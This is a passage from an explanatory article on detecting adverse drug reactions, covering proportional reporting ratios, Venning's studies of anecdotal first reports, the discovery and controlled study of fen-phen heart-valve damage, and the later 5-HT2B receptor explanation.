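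GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 1982 that the FDA took nearly five months on average to enter an adverse reaction report in its computer system. Some reports never reached the division responsible for analysing them. For one drug, GAO found two cases of aplastic anaemia and four of dangerously low blood sugar that the division had not seen.

### Computing a signal from reports alone

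Staff at reporting centres traditionally looked for signals by reading the reports. When a database holds many thousands of reports, a computer can help by calculating what share of a drug's reports name a particular reaction and comparing this with the share for all other drugs. The first share divided by the second is called the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR. A computer cannot calculate from these reports how often the drug causes the reaction, because the database has no record of the people who took the drug and stayed well.

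Here is an invented example:

| | Reports naming the reaction | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| This drug | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
| All other drugs | 500 | 100,000 | 0.5% |

PRR = (30/1,000) ÷ (500/100,000) = 3% ÷ 0.5% = 6

If this drug's reports had the same mix of reactions as reports for other drugs, about 5 of the 1,000 would include this reaction. Chance alone would almost never produce 30, so the regulator has good reason to investigate.

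The PRR is less reliable when it is based on few reports. If a new drug has only 10 reports and one of them names the reaction, the PRR is 10% ÷ 0.5% = 20. But a drug with an ordinary mix of reports would have about a 5% chance of at least one such report among its first 10. A regulator who checked thousands of drug-reaction pairs would find many high ratios by chance, so it makes sense to require a minimum number of reports as well as a high ratio.

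The method can work quickly. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* applied it to reports sent to the FDA about rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug already known to cause severe muscle breakdown. The signal appeared five to seven months after the drug went on sale in 2003. It would have appeared four to seven months sooner if every report had reached the FDA within 15 days of the reaction.

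A PRR of 6 does not mean that the drug makes the reaction six times as likely, and it does not give the incidence, which is the proportion of users who have the reaction. The PRR would be 6 whether the 30 reports came from a million users whose doctors reported every case or from 100,000 users whose doctors reported one case in 20. The incidence in the first group would be 3 in 100,000. The second group would have 600 cases, so its incidence would be 600 in 100,000, or 200 times higher.

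The ratio also depends on what else doctors report about the drug. If they sent in another 2,000 reports about a harmless rash, the same 30 reports would make up 1% of 3,000, and the PRR would fall to 2 even though the drug was no safer. A drug that doubled the frequency of every reaction might have a PRR of about 1 for all of them.

A high ratio also cannot prove that a drug caused a reaction, because patients who take the drug may be prone to the reaction anyway. Stricker and Psaty (2004), in *Detection, verification, and quantification of adverse drug reactions*, give the example of drugs for irregular heartbeat, which can themselves cause irregular heartbeat. Nobody could tell from a count of reports how much of the irregular heartbeat was due to the disease. Comparing drugs with the same use reduces this difficulty, since their users have similar illnesses. Stricker and Psaty cite one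 such comparison, which gave a strong signal of muscle breakdown for cerivastatin, another cholesterol drug. They still consider these comparisons much less reliable than a properly designed study, and judge that 30 years of searching databases for signals had contributed only modestly. By 2019, however, *Pharmacovigilance in perspective* described such searches as routine at the major regulators.

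### Under-reporting and publicity

Doctors report only a small fraction of the reactions they see. Crooks gives an example from 1966, three years after *The Lancet* published its first report of a coronary thrombosis in a woman on the pill. The regulator identified 53 women who had died of blood clots and whose general practitioners knew they were taking the pill. The general practitioners had reported two of the deaths, and pathologists later reported six more. Crooks blames pressure of work, lack of motivation and not having a reporting card to hand.

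Under-reporting always delays a signal, but it doesn't necessarily distort the PRR. If doctors reported the same fraction of every reaction to every drug, that fraction would cancel out when one share is divided by the other. This may be why yellow cards still showed that the risk of clots rose with the amount of oestrogen in the pill. Doctors reported very few of the clots, but they had no obvious reason to report them more often for one brand than for another.

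Uneven reporting is a bigger problem for the PRR, and publicity is one cause of it. Suppose a newspaper story about the drug in the example leads doctors to report 120 cases of the reaction instead of 30, while other reports stay the same. The PRR rises from 6 to about 22, even though no more patients have been harmed. A regulator who didn't know about the story might think the danger had increased.

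Requests for reports have a similar effect. In November 1997 British regulators launched a special scheme for reactions to HIV drugs. According to TSO, they received 207 reports in the first seven months, up from 112 in the previous seven. More patients may have been taking the drugs by then, but the request probably explains much of the rise. Overall reporting had also increased in the mid-1970s after the withdrawal of practolol, a heart drug that damaged the eyes and skin. The regulator introduced a safety bulletin and put reminders in prescription pads at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the increase was due to practolol.

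### Venning's test of first reports

A system built on unproven suspicions will raise some false alarms. To find out how many, Venning, a medical officer at Britain's health department, searched the 1963 issues of four leading medical journals for first reports of new drug reactions in a study published in 1982. He chose 1963 because it was just before the Yellow Card Scheme began and left 18 years for other researchers to confirm or refute the reports.

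He found 52 first reports. Five were deliberate studies of effects that researchers had reason to expect, and all five established the cause reasonably well. The other 47 were anecdotal, and many described a single patient. He first asked whether each anecdotal report was convincing on its own evidence. If it was not, he searched textbooks, databases and the regulator's files for later confirmation.

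| Evidence in the report | Reports | Accepted by 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reaction, reaction where the drug was applied, or known reaction to a new form of the drug | 14 | 14 |
| Rechallenge | 5 | 5 |
| Known pharmacology or related evidence | 8 | 8 |
| Repeated cases of a rare event | 1 | 1 |
| None of these | 19 | 7 |
| **Total** | **47** | **35** |

The first row contains reactions that hardly needed further proof, such as a patient's collapse with anaphylaxis immediately after taking a drug. *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (Aronson and Hauben, 2006) compared cases like these to catching a criminal in the act.

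Overall, Venning judged 35 of the 47 reports (74%) to be clearly correct. *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series* (Vandenbroucke, 2001) calls this record "amazingly good", but it is less impressive than it looks because Venning accepted 28 of the 35 on the strength of the original reports, without checking whether later research supported them. He tested only the 19 weaker reports, and 7 of them passed. He concluded that up to about two-thirds of such weaker reports might be false alarms, too many to justify regulatory action without further evidence.

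The 12 unconfirmed reports were not necessarily wrong. Seven described blood disorders, each in a single patient, and these could have been genuine reactions too rare for anyone to publish a second case. Four others involved conditions that are common anyway, such as hair loss in women on the pill. More anecdotes could not show whether a drug had caused these conditions, and nobody had done the controlled studies that might have shown it.

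### Mechanism as a reason to believe a report

Venning accepted eight of the reports because they fitted what doctors already knew about the drugs, more than he accepted because of rechallenge. For example, amitriptyline, an antidepressant, blocks nerve signals that keep the bowel moving, so it was easy to believe that it had caused one patient's bowel to stop. Oxytocin, given to women in labour, makes the kidneys retain water, which explained a case of water intoxication.

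Some of the eight depended on looser reasoning. Doctors already knew that the malaria drug chloroquine could make psoriasis worse, so Venning accepted that it had brought on a first attack, even though nobody could explain how. Another of the eight, the phenoxypropazine report, relied on the record of related drugs. "Known pharmacology" therefore included analogy and clinical experience as well as mechanism.

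These eight reports show that doctors can use mechanism to sort suspicions, but we can't tell how well it works because Venning did not check them against later evidence. The 19 weaker reports allow a rough check. Venning classed five of the reactions as type A, the predictable kind, and 14 as type B. By 1982, four of the five type A reactions had been confirmed, but only three of the 14 type B reactions. If type made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of type A would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The numbers are small, and Venning knew which reports had been confirmed when he published his classification. Type B reactions also tend to be rarer and so harder to confirm. Still, the result suggests that a report is more likely to be right if the drug's known effects can explain it.

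A false alarm can also have a plausible explanation, as three of the 12 unconfirmed reports did. For example, a 1963 report described a particular kind of anaemia in a patient taking the antibiotic nitrofurantoin, which is chemically related to a drug that causes the same anaemia. Nobody published another case in the next 18 years, and Venning counted the report as a probable false alarm.

### Following up and looking back

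Venning recommended that regulators use criteria like his to decide which first reports to believe, and arrange prompt studies of serious ones that remained uncertain. This mostly did not happen. In *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (2006), Loke, Price and colleagues followed up 63 new reactions first described in five journals in 1997. By 2003 nobody had examined 52 of them in further detail, and controlled studies supported only three. One British drug reference book had added warnings about 15 of the reactions, only one of which had been confirmed. The low number of confirmations doesn't show that most of the reports were wrong, since researchers had tested so few of them.

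Early controlled studies can be misleading too. In 1974 three research groups reported that women who took reserpine, a blood pressure drug, had two to three and a half times the usual risk of breast cancer. Crooks reports that four other centres then found no link, and that new studies by two of the original groups or in the same cities didn't support the finding either. By then at least one country had banned reserpine and related drugs.

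Venning's 1983 study worked backward from 18 important reactions to their discovery and found that most of the first alerts were anecdotal. Stricker and Psaty report that doctors had both detected and verified 14 of the 18 through voluntary reporting, mostly in medical journals. The study shows how important reactions come to light, while the 1982 study shows how far a first report can be trusted, though neither could include a harm that everyone had missed.

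Anecdotal reports are much better for finding some harms than others. Vandenbroucke cites a rule of thumb from research on workplace poisons. A doctor or agency is likely to notice a new hazard unaided only after seeing about four cases in a short time, and only if the hazard makes the illness at least four times as common. Thalidomide easily met the second condition, but a drug that made heart attacks 50% more common would not.

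Reports can also take years to appear. Among drugs launched after 1960 and later withdrawn, the median time from launch to the first published report was four years, according to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. Venning proposed looking for reactions earlier, during trials, by recording every adverse event whether or not anyone blamed the drug. Investigators could then check whether events became more common at higher doses, or compare the same patient on and off the drug.

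British experts had already discussed doing something similar after a drug went on sale. At a meeting recorded with Crooks's paper, one speaker described a plan to monitor the first 2,500 patients to take each new drug. Even if none of them suffered a particular harm, by the rule of three it could still affect up to about 1 in 800 people. William Inman, who had studied the pill and blood clots, wanted doctors in the scheme to record all adverse events. He warned that this would need far more resources than the existing system, which had four people at headquarters and 60 in the field. Researchers later tried a version called prescription event monitoring, but Stricker and Psaty write that it proved harder than expected.

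## Fen-phen: heart-valve damage seen in the clinic, 1973 to 1997

By the mid-1990s American doctors could send spontaneous reports to the FDA through a national scheme called MedWatch, but the discovery that fen-phen, a popular pair of diet pills, damaged heart valves began in the clinic. A technician in North Dakota noticed strange-looking valves in patients in 1994, and a surgeon in Minnesota did in 1996. Their hospitals did not compare cases until January 1997.

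### Two approved drugs and an unapproved combination

Fen-phen was a combination of two appetite suppressants, fenfluramine and phentermine. Fenfluramine makes nerve cells release serotonin, a chemical messenger, and slows its removal, while phentermine acts mainly through another messenger, noradrenaline. The FDA approved phentermine in 1959 and fenfluramine in 1973, each to be taken alone for a few weeks. In 1996 it approved dexfenfluramine, one of fenfluramine's two mirror-image forms, for longer use by very obese people, although no trial had established that it was safe beyond a year.

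The FDA never approved the combination, but American doctors may prescribe an approved drug in unapproved ways, a practice called off-label use. *Diet Drug Debacle* (Fackelmann, 1997) describes how prescribing soared after 1992 reports that people lost a lot of weight on the two drugs. Diet clinics hired doctors who would prescribe the combination even to the mildly overweight. In 1996, US prescriptions for the two drugs exceeded 18 million.

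A patient on both drugs needed a prescription for each, so there were far fewer patients than prescriptions. *Cardiac Valvulopathy Associated with Exposure to Fenfluramine or Dexfenfluramine* (1997), a report from the CDC, the US public health agency, estimates that between 1.2 and 4.7 million Americans had taken either form of fenfluramine since 1995. The estimate divides 14 million prescriptions, each lasting about a month, by a typical course of 12 months for the low figure and three months for the high one.

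### Why 24 years passed without an alarm

The damage takes months to develop, and patients who followed the label stopped after a few weeks. Jollis, Landolfo and colleagues (2000), in *Fenfluramine and Phentermine and Cardiovascular Findings*, compared fen-phen users with untreated patients. The odds of a leaking aortic valve were 1.5 times as high in people who had taken the drugs for three to six months, a difference that could have been due to chance, and 6.2 times as high in those who had taken them for more than two years.

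Trials did not reveal the harm either. *Appetite suppressants and valvular heart disease* (Loke, Derry and Pritchard-Copley, 2002) found 57 randomised trials of these drugs, lasting 17 weeks on average. Among 2,907 treated patients, the trial investigators recorded one case of valve disease, which they judged unrelated to treatment. If there had been no cases in that many patients, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the risk at about 1 in 1,000.

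But the rule assumes that investigators would have noticed the harm if it had occurred, and they probably would not have. *Risk of valvular heart disease associated with use of fenfluramine* (Hopkins and Polukoff, 2003) collected later studies in which every participant had a heart scan. Of 2,222 participants who had not taken the drugs, 77 (3.5%) had at least a mild aortic leak. At that rate, nearly 80 of the 2,252 untreated patients in the 57 trials should have had one. The investigators reported none, so they can't have been scanning hearts routinely.

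Most of the damage can't be detected without a scan. Patients often feel well until a valve is leaking badly. A doctor may hear a murmur through a stethoscope, but in the FDA's later survey only 17% of the people with leaking valves had an audible murmur, and obesity makes murmurs harder to hear. A scan costs far more than a physical examination, and doctors had no reason to order one for a dieter who seemed healthy.

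When a patient fell ill, her cardiologist could find other explanations. Valve leaks become more common with age, and on a scan the damaged mitral valves looked much like those of people who had once had rheumatic fever. The cardiologist might also not know that she was taking the pills. Heidi Connolly, a cardiologist at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, told the *New York Times* that patients were embarrassed to be taking the pills and did not mention them. None of the 24 women whose cases she later published had her heart problems evaluated by the doctor who had prescribed the pills, whereas McBride had prescribed thalidomide to the mothers himself.

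### Fargo and the Mayo Clinic

Pam Ruff made ultrasound pictures of the heart (echocardiograms) as a cardiac sonographer at MeritCare Medical Center in Fargo, North Dakota. In December 1994, according to Fackelmann, she saw leaking valves in two fairly young women and found from their charts that both had taken fen-phen. She whispered to one of them, "I think it's those pills," according to Prairie Public's local radio history *Finding Fen-Phen* (2004).

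Ruff asked MeritCare's cardiologists about a link. They put it down to chance and pointed out that nobody had reported valve trouble with these drugs before. Chance was a defensible explanation for only two cases, and Vandenbroucke cites a rule of thumb from workplace poisons that would have called for about four. The lack of earlier reports was a weaker argument, since hardly anyone had been looking. Ruff kept a database and collected 20 files over the next two years, all on women, most of them in their thirties or forties. None of the women had a history of rheumatic fever.

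Meanwhile, surgeons at the Mayo Clinic had found a similar case. Connolly, Crary and colleagues (1997), in *Valvular Heart Disease Associated with Fenfluramine–Phentermine*, trace their discovery to May 1996, when a 41-year-old woman had surgery on a badly leaking mitral valve. Her surgeon, Hartzell Schaff, saw that the valve was glistening white. It looked like the valves of patients who had taken ergotamine, a migraine drug, for long periods, but she had never taken it. That July, when another of her valves began to leak, a second doctor learned that she had taken fen-phen for 25 months.

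In January 1997 a Fargo cardiologist, Jack Crary, called Mayo to ask whether anyone knew of a connection between diet drugs and valve disease. He had begun treating a woman on fen-phen who had signs of heart failure and a murmur that none of her earlier doctors had noted. Because of her case, he went back to Ruff's files. He sent Mayo the records and scans of 12 patients, whose valves closely resembled those of the Mayo patients. A pathologist examined tissue from two of the Fargo women under the microscope and found white plaques stuck onto valves whose underlying structure was intact, exactly as in patients damaged by ergotamine.

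More cases turned up by accident over the next three months. A woman who had had a valve repaired at Mayo told her surgeon that another valve was leaking, and he found that she too had taken the pills. A different hospital sent Mayo a damaged valve for an opinion. In April a Mayo cardiologist working in another city saw a breathless patient on fen-phen and asked a colleague whether the drugs could be the cause, without knowing that anyone else had raised the question. With seven more from Fargo, the doctors had 24 cases, 19 of them from MeritCare.

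Connolly and colleagues call the link between the cases a "serendipitous connection". They found it because doctors happened to talk to each other, not by searching a database or asking other clinics for suspected cases. The discovery came late. All 14 million prescriptions that the CDC counted were written after Ruff first voiced her suspicion. Critics quoted by Fackelmann blamed MedWatch, which relied on doctors to notice an unusual reaction and report it. Ruff's experience suggests that doctors can be reluctant to be the first to report one.

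The published paper reports that the sonographers picked out the first 12 Fargo patients because their valves looked peculiar, and that their records then showed all 12 had taken fen-phen. If so, this was strong evidence. Even if one in ten women in Fargo had taken the pills, the chance that 12 patients chosen only for their valves would all be users is one in a trillion. But in Fackelmann's account, Ruff suspected the pills from the start and gathered files on women who had taken them. In that case, all 12 were users mostly because of how she chose them.

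The appearance of the valves was better evidence. One cardiologist told the *New York Times* that he had seen only one similar case in 20 years. Leaking valves of any kind are also unusual in younger people. *Valve Disease and Diet Pills* (Aurigemma and Gaasch, 1998) cites a study in which none of 61 healthy volunteers under 50 had any aortic leak. The average age of the 24 women was 44, and five of them had already needed surgery. Connolly and colleagues concluded that chance was an unlikely explanation but that they could not establish cause without a control group. Only one of the women had had a scan before treatment, and it was normal.

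### Could theory have predicted the damage?

Doctors already had evidence from which they might have predicted the valve damage. Fenfluramine suppresses appetite by releasing serotonin. A 1992 paper had described valve damage from ergotamine and similar migraine drugs, which resemble serotonin chemically. The pathologist William Edwards co-wrote both that paper and the later fen-phen paper. Carcinoid tumours, which secrete serotonin, were also known to scar heart valves, and a 1995 study had found more serotonin in the blood of carcinoid patients with heart damage than in those without.

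Anyone who had put these facts together could easily have tested the idea. At the rates researchers later found, scans of 100 people who had taken fen-phen for a year would have shown about 14 with leaking aortic valves, when about four would be expected without the drug. Fackelmann gives a price of several thousand dollars a scan, so the test would have cost less than a million dollars.

Still, the theory was much less clear beforehand than it looks now. Wong, Reddy and Klein (1998) point out several difficulties with it in *Anorectic drugs and valvular heart disease*. Carcinoid tumours mostly damage valves on the right side of the heart, because the lungs break down much of the serotonin before the blood reaches the left side. Fen-phen damaged the left side in every early case. Serotonin levels in the blood also seemed to fall in people taking the drugs, and Europeans had taken them for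 years without similar reports. Common antidepressants such as Prozac also affect serotonin, so anyone who suspected all such drugs would have had to suspect them too. Researchers had not yet identified the receptor through which fenfluramine harms valves.

Theory could therefore have justified a precautionary check for valve damage, but not a confident prediction of it. Nobody did such a check, even though doctors already knew that fenfluramine could cause pulmonary hypertension, a rare and often fatal narrowing of the arteries in the lungs. Connolly and colleagues knew of no animal studies of fenfluramine combined with phentermine.

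Schaff came closest to using the theory. Kolata (1997), in *2 Popular Diet Pills Linked to Problems With Heart Valves*, reports that he asked the Mayo pharmacy two things: were the pills similar to serotonin, and were there any reports of damage to the mitral valve? The pharmacy told him no. (In her version the patient told Schaff about the pills herself, whereas the published paper has another doctor learning of them two months after the operation.)

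The pharmacy was right that no one had reported the problem before. Its answer about serotonin may also have been literally correct, because fenfluramine releases serotonin and need not resemble it, but it would have been more useful to ask what the drugs did to serotonin. As in Fargo, a doctor had a sound suspicion but found no earlier reports. Connolly told Kolata that they could not claim cause and effect from that one patient, and they took the matter no further until more patients arrived.

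Existing knowledge made the damage recognisable once a surgeon could see the valve. It let a pathologist match tissue from Fargo to cases he already understood, and it probably made the 24 cases far more persuasive than 24 unexplained leaks would have been. But it did not lead anyone to look for the damage in advance. Ruff's suspicion, the earliest on record, came from seeing two young women with the same rare problem and the same prescription, not from anything known about serotonin.

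### From announcement to withdrawal

*The New England Journal of Medicine* planned to publish the 24 cases on 28 August 1997 but let the authors announce them on 8 July because so many people were taking the drugs. The FDA wrote to 700,000 doctors and institutions asking them to report similar cases. It knew of 33 cases on the day of the announcement, 101 by the end of August and 144 by the end of September. The publicity probably accounts for most of this increase, so the totals are a poor measure of the size of the risk.

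The publicity did help to identify which drug was responsible. Lauralyn Cannistra, a cardiologist in Rhode Island, heard the news and realised that a 32-year-old patient of hers with damaged valves had been taking dexfenfluramine, a form of fenfluramine that the FDA had approved for long-term use only a year before. Of the 113 reports that met the FDA's definition of valve disease, 18 involved patients who had taken fenfluramine or dexfenfluramine without phentermine, and none involved phentermine alone. This implicated both forms of fenfluramine, whereas Connolly and colleagues had suggested that the two drugs in fen-phen might be harmful because they acted together.

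At the end of August the FDA was still asking only for a prominent warning. Its *"Fen-Phen" Update*, dated 28 August, describes a causal link as not conclusively established. Within days the agency received scans from five clinics that had examined users with no obvious heart symptoms. Of these users, 32.8% had at least a mild leak in the aortic valve or a moderate leak in the mitral valve. The FDA asked the manufacturers to withdraw both forms of fenfluramine, and they agreed on 15 September, while phentermine stayed on sale.

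The CDC report attributes the decision to those five surveys. *FDA fenfluramine/Redux epidemiological analysis of HMO records supports findings of valvulopathy* (1997), from the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, adds that patient records from an Oregon health plan helped convince the agency. Wong and colleagues describe a search of insurance claims in another FDA-funded programme. None of 25 scans taken before fenfluramine treatment showed a significant leak, compared with four of nine taken afterwards. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but doctors may have ordered the later scans because the patients already had symptoms. Investigators could have run such searches years earlier if they had known which illness to look for.

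### The controlled studies

The drugs were withdrawn before they had been proven to cause valve disease. In January 1998 Wong and colleagues called the withdrawal prudent but described the evidence of causation as "still speculative". They thought that rapid weight loss might be responsible, or that the association might be a coincidence. Answering those doubts required the same scans of people who had not taken the drugs.

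*The prevalence of cardiac valvular insufficiency assessed by transthoracic echocardiography* (Khan, Herzog and colleagues, 1998), the first large comparison, appeared that September. It compared 233 obese patients who had taken the drugs with 233 people, matched for sex and similar in age, height and weight, who had not. By the FDA's definition, 22.7% of the patients and 1.3% of the controls had valve disease.

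Neil Weissman's group had the strongest design, a randomised trial of dexfenfluramine against placebo in about 1,000 obese patients. The drug's withdrawal ended the trial early, after an average of two and a half months of treatment. The investigators kept the treatment assignments secret while they scanned the patients. In a third study, Bruce Shively's group compared users of dexfenfluramine alone with matched controls at 26 sites. The largest studies followed in 2000. *Valvular abnormalities and cardiovascular status following exposure to dexfenfluramine or phentermine/fenfluramine* (Gardin, Schumacher and colleagues, 2000) covered 1,473 people at 25 centres, and a study by Jollis and colleagues covered more than 1,800 from 33 practices. In both, the doctors reading the scans did not know who had taken the drugs.

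The rates below are for at least a mild aortic leak. For most of the studies, they are calculated from the raw counts that Hopkins and Polukoff compiled.

| Study | Drug | Average months of use | Users with a leak | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weissman, 1998 | Dexfenfluramine | 2.4 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Gardin and colleagues | Dexfenfluramine | 6 | 8.9% | 4.1% |
| Shively, 1999 | Dexfenfluramine | 7 | 6.3% | 2.1% |
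| Gardin and colleagues | Fen-phen | 12 | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Jollis and colleagues | Fen-phen | about 12 | 8.8% | 3.6% |
| Khan and colleagues | Either | 21 | 21.9% | 1.3% |

Every study found more valve leaks in users of the drug than in non-users, and the rates tend to rise with the length of use. The difference in Weissman's trial was small enough to be due to chance, as one would expect after ten weeks of treatment. The FDA protected patients by withdrawing the drug, but this also ended the one experiment that might have shown directly whether the drug damaged valves.

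Donna Ryan's group addressed another objection in a smaller study, that users might have had leaking valves before they started. Her patients had been scanned before treatment as part of a long-term research project. Of 79 whose valves had been sound, 13 (16%) had an aortic leak after an average of 17 months. Weight loss is harder to rule out as the cause, because matched controls who never dieted would not have lost weight. But weight loss wouldn't explain why the plaques looked like those caused by ergotamine.

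### Why the first figures were too high

The FDA's survey had suggested that one user in three had valve disease. In 2002 Loke and colleagues pooled six controlled studies and estimated that the drugs had caused an aortic leak in 4.9% of users, or about one in 20.

The background rate of valve leaks explains part of the gap. The surveys had no control group, so the FDA compared the users with participants in an earlier study, CARDIA, who were aged 23 to 35. The typical survey patient was 48, and older people have more leaks whether or not they take diet pills. The matched controls in the later studies mostly had rates of around 4%. Subtracting that from the survey rate still leaves close to 30%.

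The survey patients had also taken the drugs for longer than most users, with a median of 14 months. Longer use cannot be the whole explanation, because Jollis and colleagues found aortic leaks in only 13.7% of people who had taken fen-phen for one to two years, compared with about 28% of patients in the surveys.

How clinics chose patients and how analysts read the scans may explain some of the remaining difference. More than two-thirds of the survey patients were in convenience samples, in which clinics scanned whoever was easy to recruit. But the Minnesota clinic chose its patients at random and also found a rate of at least 30%. When a scan fell between two grades, the analysts recorded the worse one, although choosing the milder grade made little difference, according to the CDC report. Doctors may also see leaks more readily when they know that a patient took a suspect drug, but Dahl,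 Allen and colleagues (2008) found the opposite at one large clinic. In *Valvular regurgitation and surgery associated with fenfluramine use*, they report aortic leaks in 19.4% of users when the readers did not know about the drug and 14.4% when they did.

Some valves also recovered. The Dahl group scanned 5,743 former users in Utah and found aortic leaks in 20.5% of those first scanned before 2000 and 12.1% of those first scanned later. The Los Angeles Times' *Studies Look at Heart Woes in Diet Pill Users* describes a study of 43 people with damaged aortic valves, in which 19 had improved by the second scan and two had got worse. Jollis and colleagues scanned their patients an average of 15 months after treatment, so they probably missed some leaks that had healed. The one-in-three estimate was much too high for the average user, but it may have been roughly right for long-term users scanned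 while still taking the pills. Hopkins and Polukoff cite a later study that found valve disease in 30% of current users.

Hopkins and Polukoff also argue that the usual comparisons understate the danger. Loke and colleagues had calculated that users were 2.3 times as likely as other people to have an aortic leak. Hopkins and Polukoff put the relative risk at nearly 20. They excluded leaks that users would have had anyway, and they accounted for users' new leaks having developed within months, while other people's had built up over years. The two estimates differ much less on the number of people harmed. In the raw counts, 9.6% of users and 3.5% of others had a leak, or one extra case for every 16 users, which is close to Loke and colleagues' estimate of one in 20.

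Both sides of this argument had money at stake. Hopkins and Polukoff consulted for lawyers suing on behalf of users. Wyeth-Ayerst, which marketed the drugs, sponsored Gardin's study, as his university disclosed (UC Irvine, 1998). That study still found a clear excess of aortic leaks, but no increase in serious cardiac events.

Most of the leaks were mild, and far fewer people needed surgery. Dahl and colleagues counted 25 users whose valve operations were clearly due to the drugs, or 1 in 230 of those they scanned. They estimated that about half the county's users had come to their clinic, so if none of the others needed an operation, the rate would be 1 in 460. At that rate, there would have been between 2,600 and 10,000 operations nationwide, based on the CDC's estimate of how many Americans took the drugs.

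## Mechanisms identified afterwards and used for screening, 1997 to 2026

When the manufacturers withdrew fenfluramine in September 1997, nobody knew how it damaged heart valves. The drug lowers serotonin in the blood, so extra serotonin there could not be the explanation. In *Evidence for Possible Involvement of 5-HT2B Receptors in the Cardiac Valvulopathy*, Rothman, Baumann and colleagues (2000) looked for another mechanism, partly because some doctors were urging caution with every drug that acts on serotonin, and knowing the mechanism could show which of these drugs were dangerous.

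### From pill to leaking valve

The damage begins when the liver removes a small piece of the fenfluramine molecule, turning it into norfenfluramine. The blood carries norfenfluramine to the heart valves, where it attaches to the 5-HT2B receptor, a protein on the surface of the valve's cells. This is one of about 14 types of receptor for serotonin, whose chemical name is 5-hydroxytryptamine, or 5-HT. Norfenfluramine activates the receptor, as serotonin normally does.

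The cells involved are valve interstitial cells, which maintain the valve's tissue. In a healthy adult, most of them are dormant and a few active ones carry out routine repairs, according to Pagnozzi and Butcher (2017), in *Mechanotransduction Mechanisms in Mitral Valve Physiology and Disease Pathogenesis*. According to Hutcheson, Setola and colleagues (2011), in *Serotonin Receptors and Heart Valve Disease*, when a drug activates the receptor, calcium is released inside the cell, and a chain of enzymes makes the cell divide and secrete collagen and other structural material. The cell also makes more of a growth factor, TGF-β, which activates other cells and causes them to make still more. The valve's flaps thicken and no longer close fully, so blood leaks backwards. Researchers worked out much of this chain in cells from the heart wall, so some details may differ in the valves.

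This pathway explains why a few weeks of fen-phen did little harm, since tissue takes months to build up, and why the damaged valves had white plaques on their surface.

### The receptor experiments of 2000

Rothman and colleagues reasoned that the harmful drugs must all activate some receptor that the harmless ones do not. They tested 14 substances on 11 types of serotonin receptor. Nine were linked to valve damage: three forms of fenfluramine, three of norfenfluramine, the migraine drugs ergotamine and methysergide, and methylergonovine, which the body makes from methysergide. The five that were not linked to valve damage included phentermine, Prozac and the antidepressant trazodone.

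The researchers first applied each substance to the receptors at a single high concentration. If it displaced more than half of a radioactive marker, they tested it at seven concentrations to measure how tightly it attached. They also tested whether it activated the most relevant receptors, because a substance that attaches to a receptor may only block it.

The table gives their main results for 5-HT2B. The binding figure is the concentration, in nanomoles per litre (nM), at which a substance would occupy half the receptors, so a lower figure means tighter binding.

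| Substance | Linked to valve damage | Binding (nM) | Maximum activation (serotonin = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexfenfluramine | Yes | 5,099 | 38% |
| Norfenfluramine made from dexfenfluramine | Yes | 11 | 73% |
| Ergotamine | Yes | 3 | 56% |
| Methylergonovine | Yes | 0.5 | 40% |
| mCPP, made from trazodone | No | 3 | 43% |
| Trazodone | No | 74 | Blocks the receptor |
| Prozac | No | 5,030 | None |
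| Phentermine | No | Over 10,000 | None |

Dexfenfluramine binds about as weakly as Prozac, but the liver turns it into a compound that binds about 450 times more tightly. Anyone who measured only the original drug's binding could easily have thought it safe.

Other drugs helped to rule out other receptors. Sumatriptan, a migraine drug, strongly activates 5-HT1B and 5-HT1D, and many people take it without valve trouble. The same is true of buspirone, an anxiety drug that activates 5-HT1A. Norfenfluramine also activates 5-HT2C, but heart valves contain very little of that receptor.

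A group at the drug company DuPont reached the same conclusion that year and also considered the dose. They estimated that patients had about 48 nM of free norfenfluramine in their blood. In their experiments 24 nM was enough to activate 5-HT2B to half its maximum. If activation follows the simplest binding curve, the fraction of the maximum at concentration *C* is

*C*/(*C* + *K*) = 48/(48 + 24) = 67%

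where *K* is the half-maximum concentration. For the related receptor 5-HT2A, *K* was about 3,100 nM, which gives less than 2%. Ordinary doses of fenfluramine were therefore enough to activate 5-HT2B strongly and 5-HT2A hardly at all.

One harmless substance did not fit. The body turns trazodone into mCPP, which activates 5-HT2B about as much as methylergonovine does, yet trazodone has no record of damaging valves. Rothman and colleagues suggested that trazodone blocks the receptor and so keeps mCPP off it. Their own figures leave this uncertain. When two substances compete for a receptor, the share occupied by the first is

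(*A*/*K*ₐ) ÷ (1 + *A*/*K*ₐ + *B*/*K*ᵦ)

where *A* and *B* are their concentrations and each *K* is the concentration at which that substance alone would fill half the receptors. Suppose a patient has 300 nM of mCPP and five times as much trazodone, which is typical. If *K* for mCPP is 64 nM, the figure from the activation tests, trazodone cuts mCPP's share from 82% to 18%. If it is 3.2 nM, the figure from the binding tests, mCPP still occupies 81%.

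Animal experiments later gave stronger evidence for the receptor's role. *Dexfenfluramine and Pergolide Cause Heart Valve Disease via Valve Metabolic Reprogramming* (Oury, Maréchal and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which other researchers gave mice norfenfluramine for a long period. The drug damaged the valves of normal mice, but not of mice that lacked the 5-HT2B gene or received a drug that blocks the receptor. Depleting the animals' own serotonin did not protect them. These results are close to proof that norfenfluramine acts directly on the receptor, at least in mice.

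The steps after that are less certain. Oury and colleagues gave rabbits dexfenfluramine, the Parkinson's drug pergolide or a high dose of serotonin for 16 weeks. All three damaged the valves, but each of the drugs changed the activity of at least 2,600 genes, while serotonin changed only 533. It is also unclear why the drugs mostly damage the left side of the heart while serotonin-secreting tumours mostly damage the right. Rothman and colleagues doubt that the lungs protect the left side from the tumours' serotonin, because doctors find very high serotonin levels in these patients' arms, which receive blood from the left side.

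### Pergolide: harm seen first, then explained

In December 2000, Rothman and colleagues recommended screening every drug with serotonin activity, and its breakdown products, for activation of 5-HT2B. *3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine (MDMA, "Ecstasy") induces fenfluramine-like proliferative actions* (2003) describes pergolide as a drug already shown to damage valves, and uses it to check that the test could recognise a harmful drug. Even so, doctors sometimes cite pergolide as the first success of Rothman's approach, and Hutcheson and colleagues write that the 2003 study correctly predicted its valve damage.

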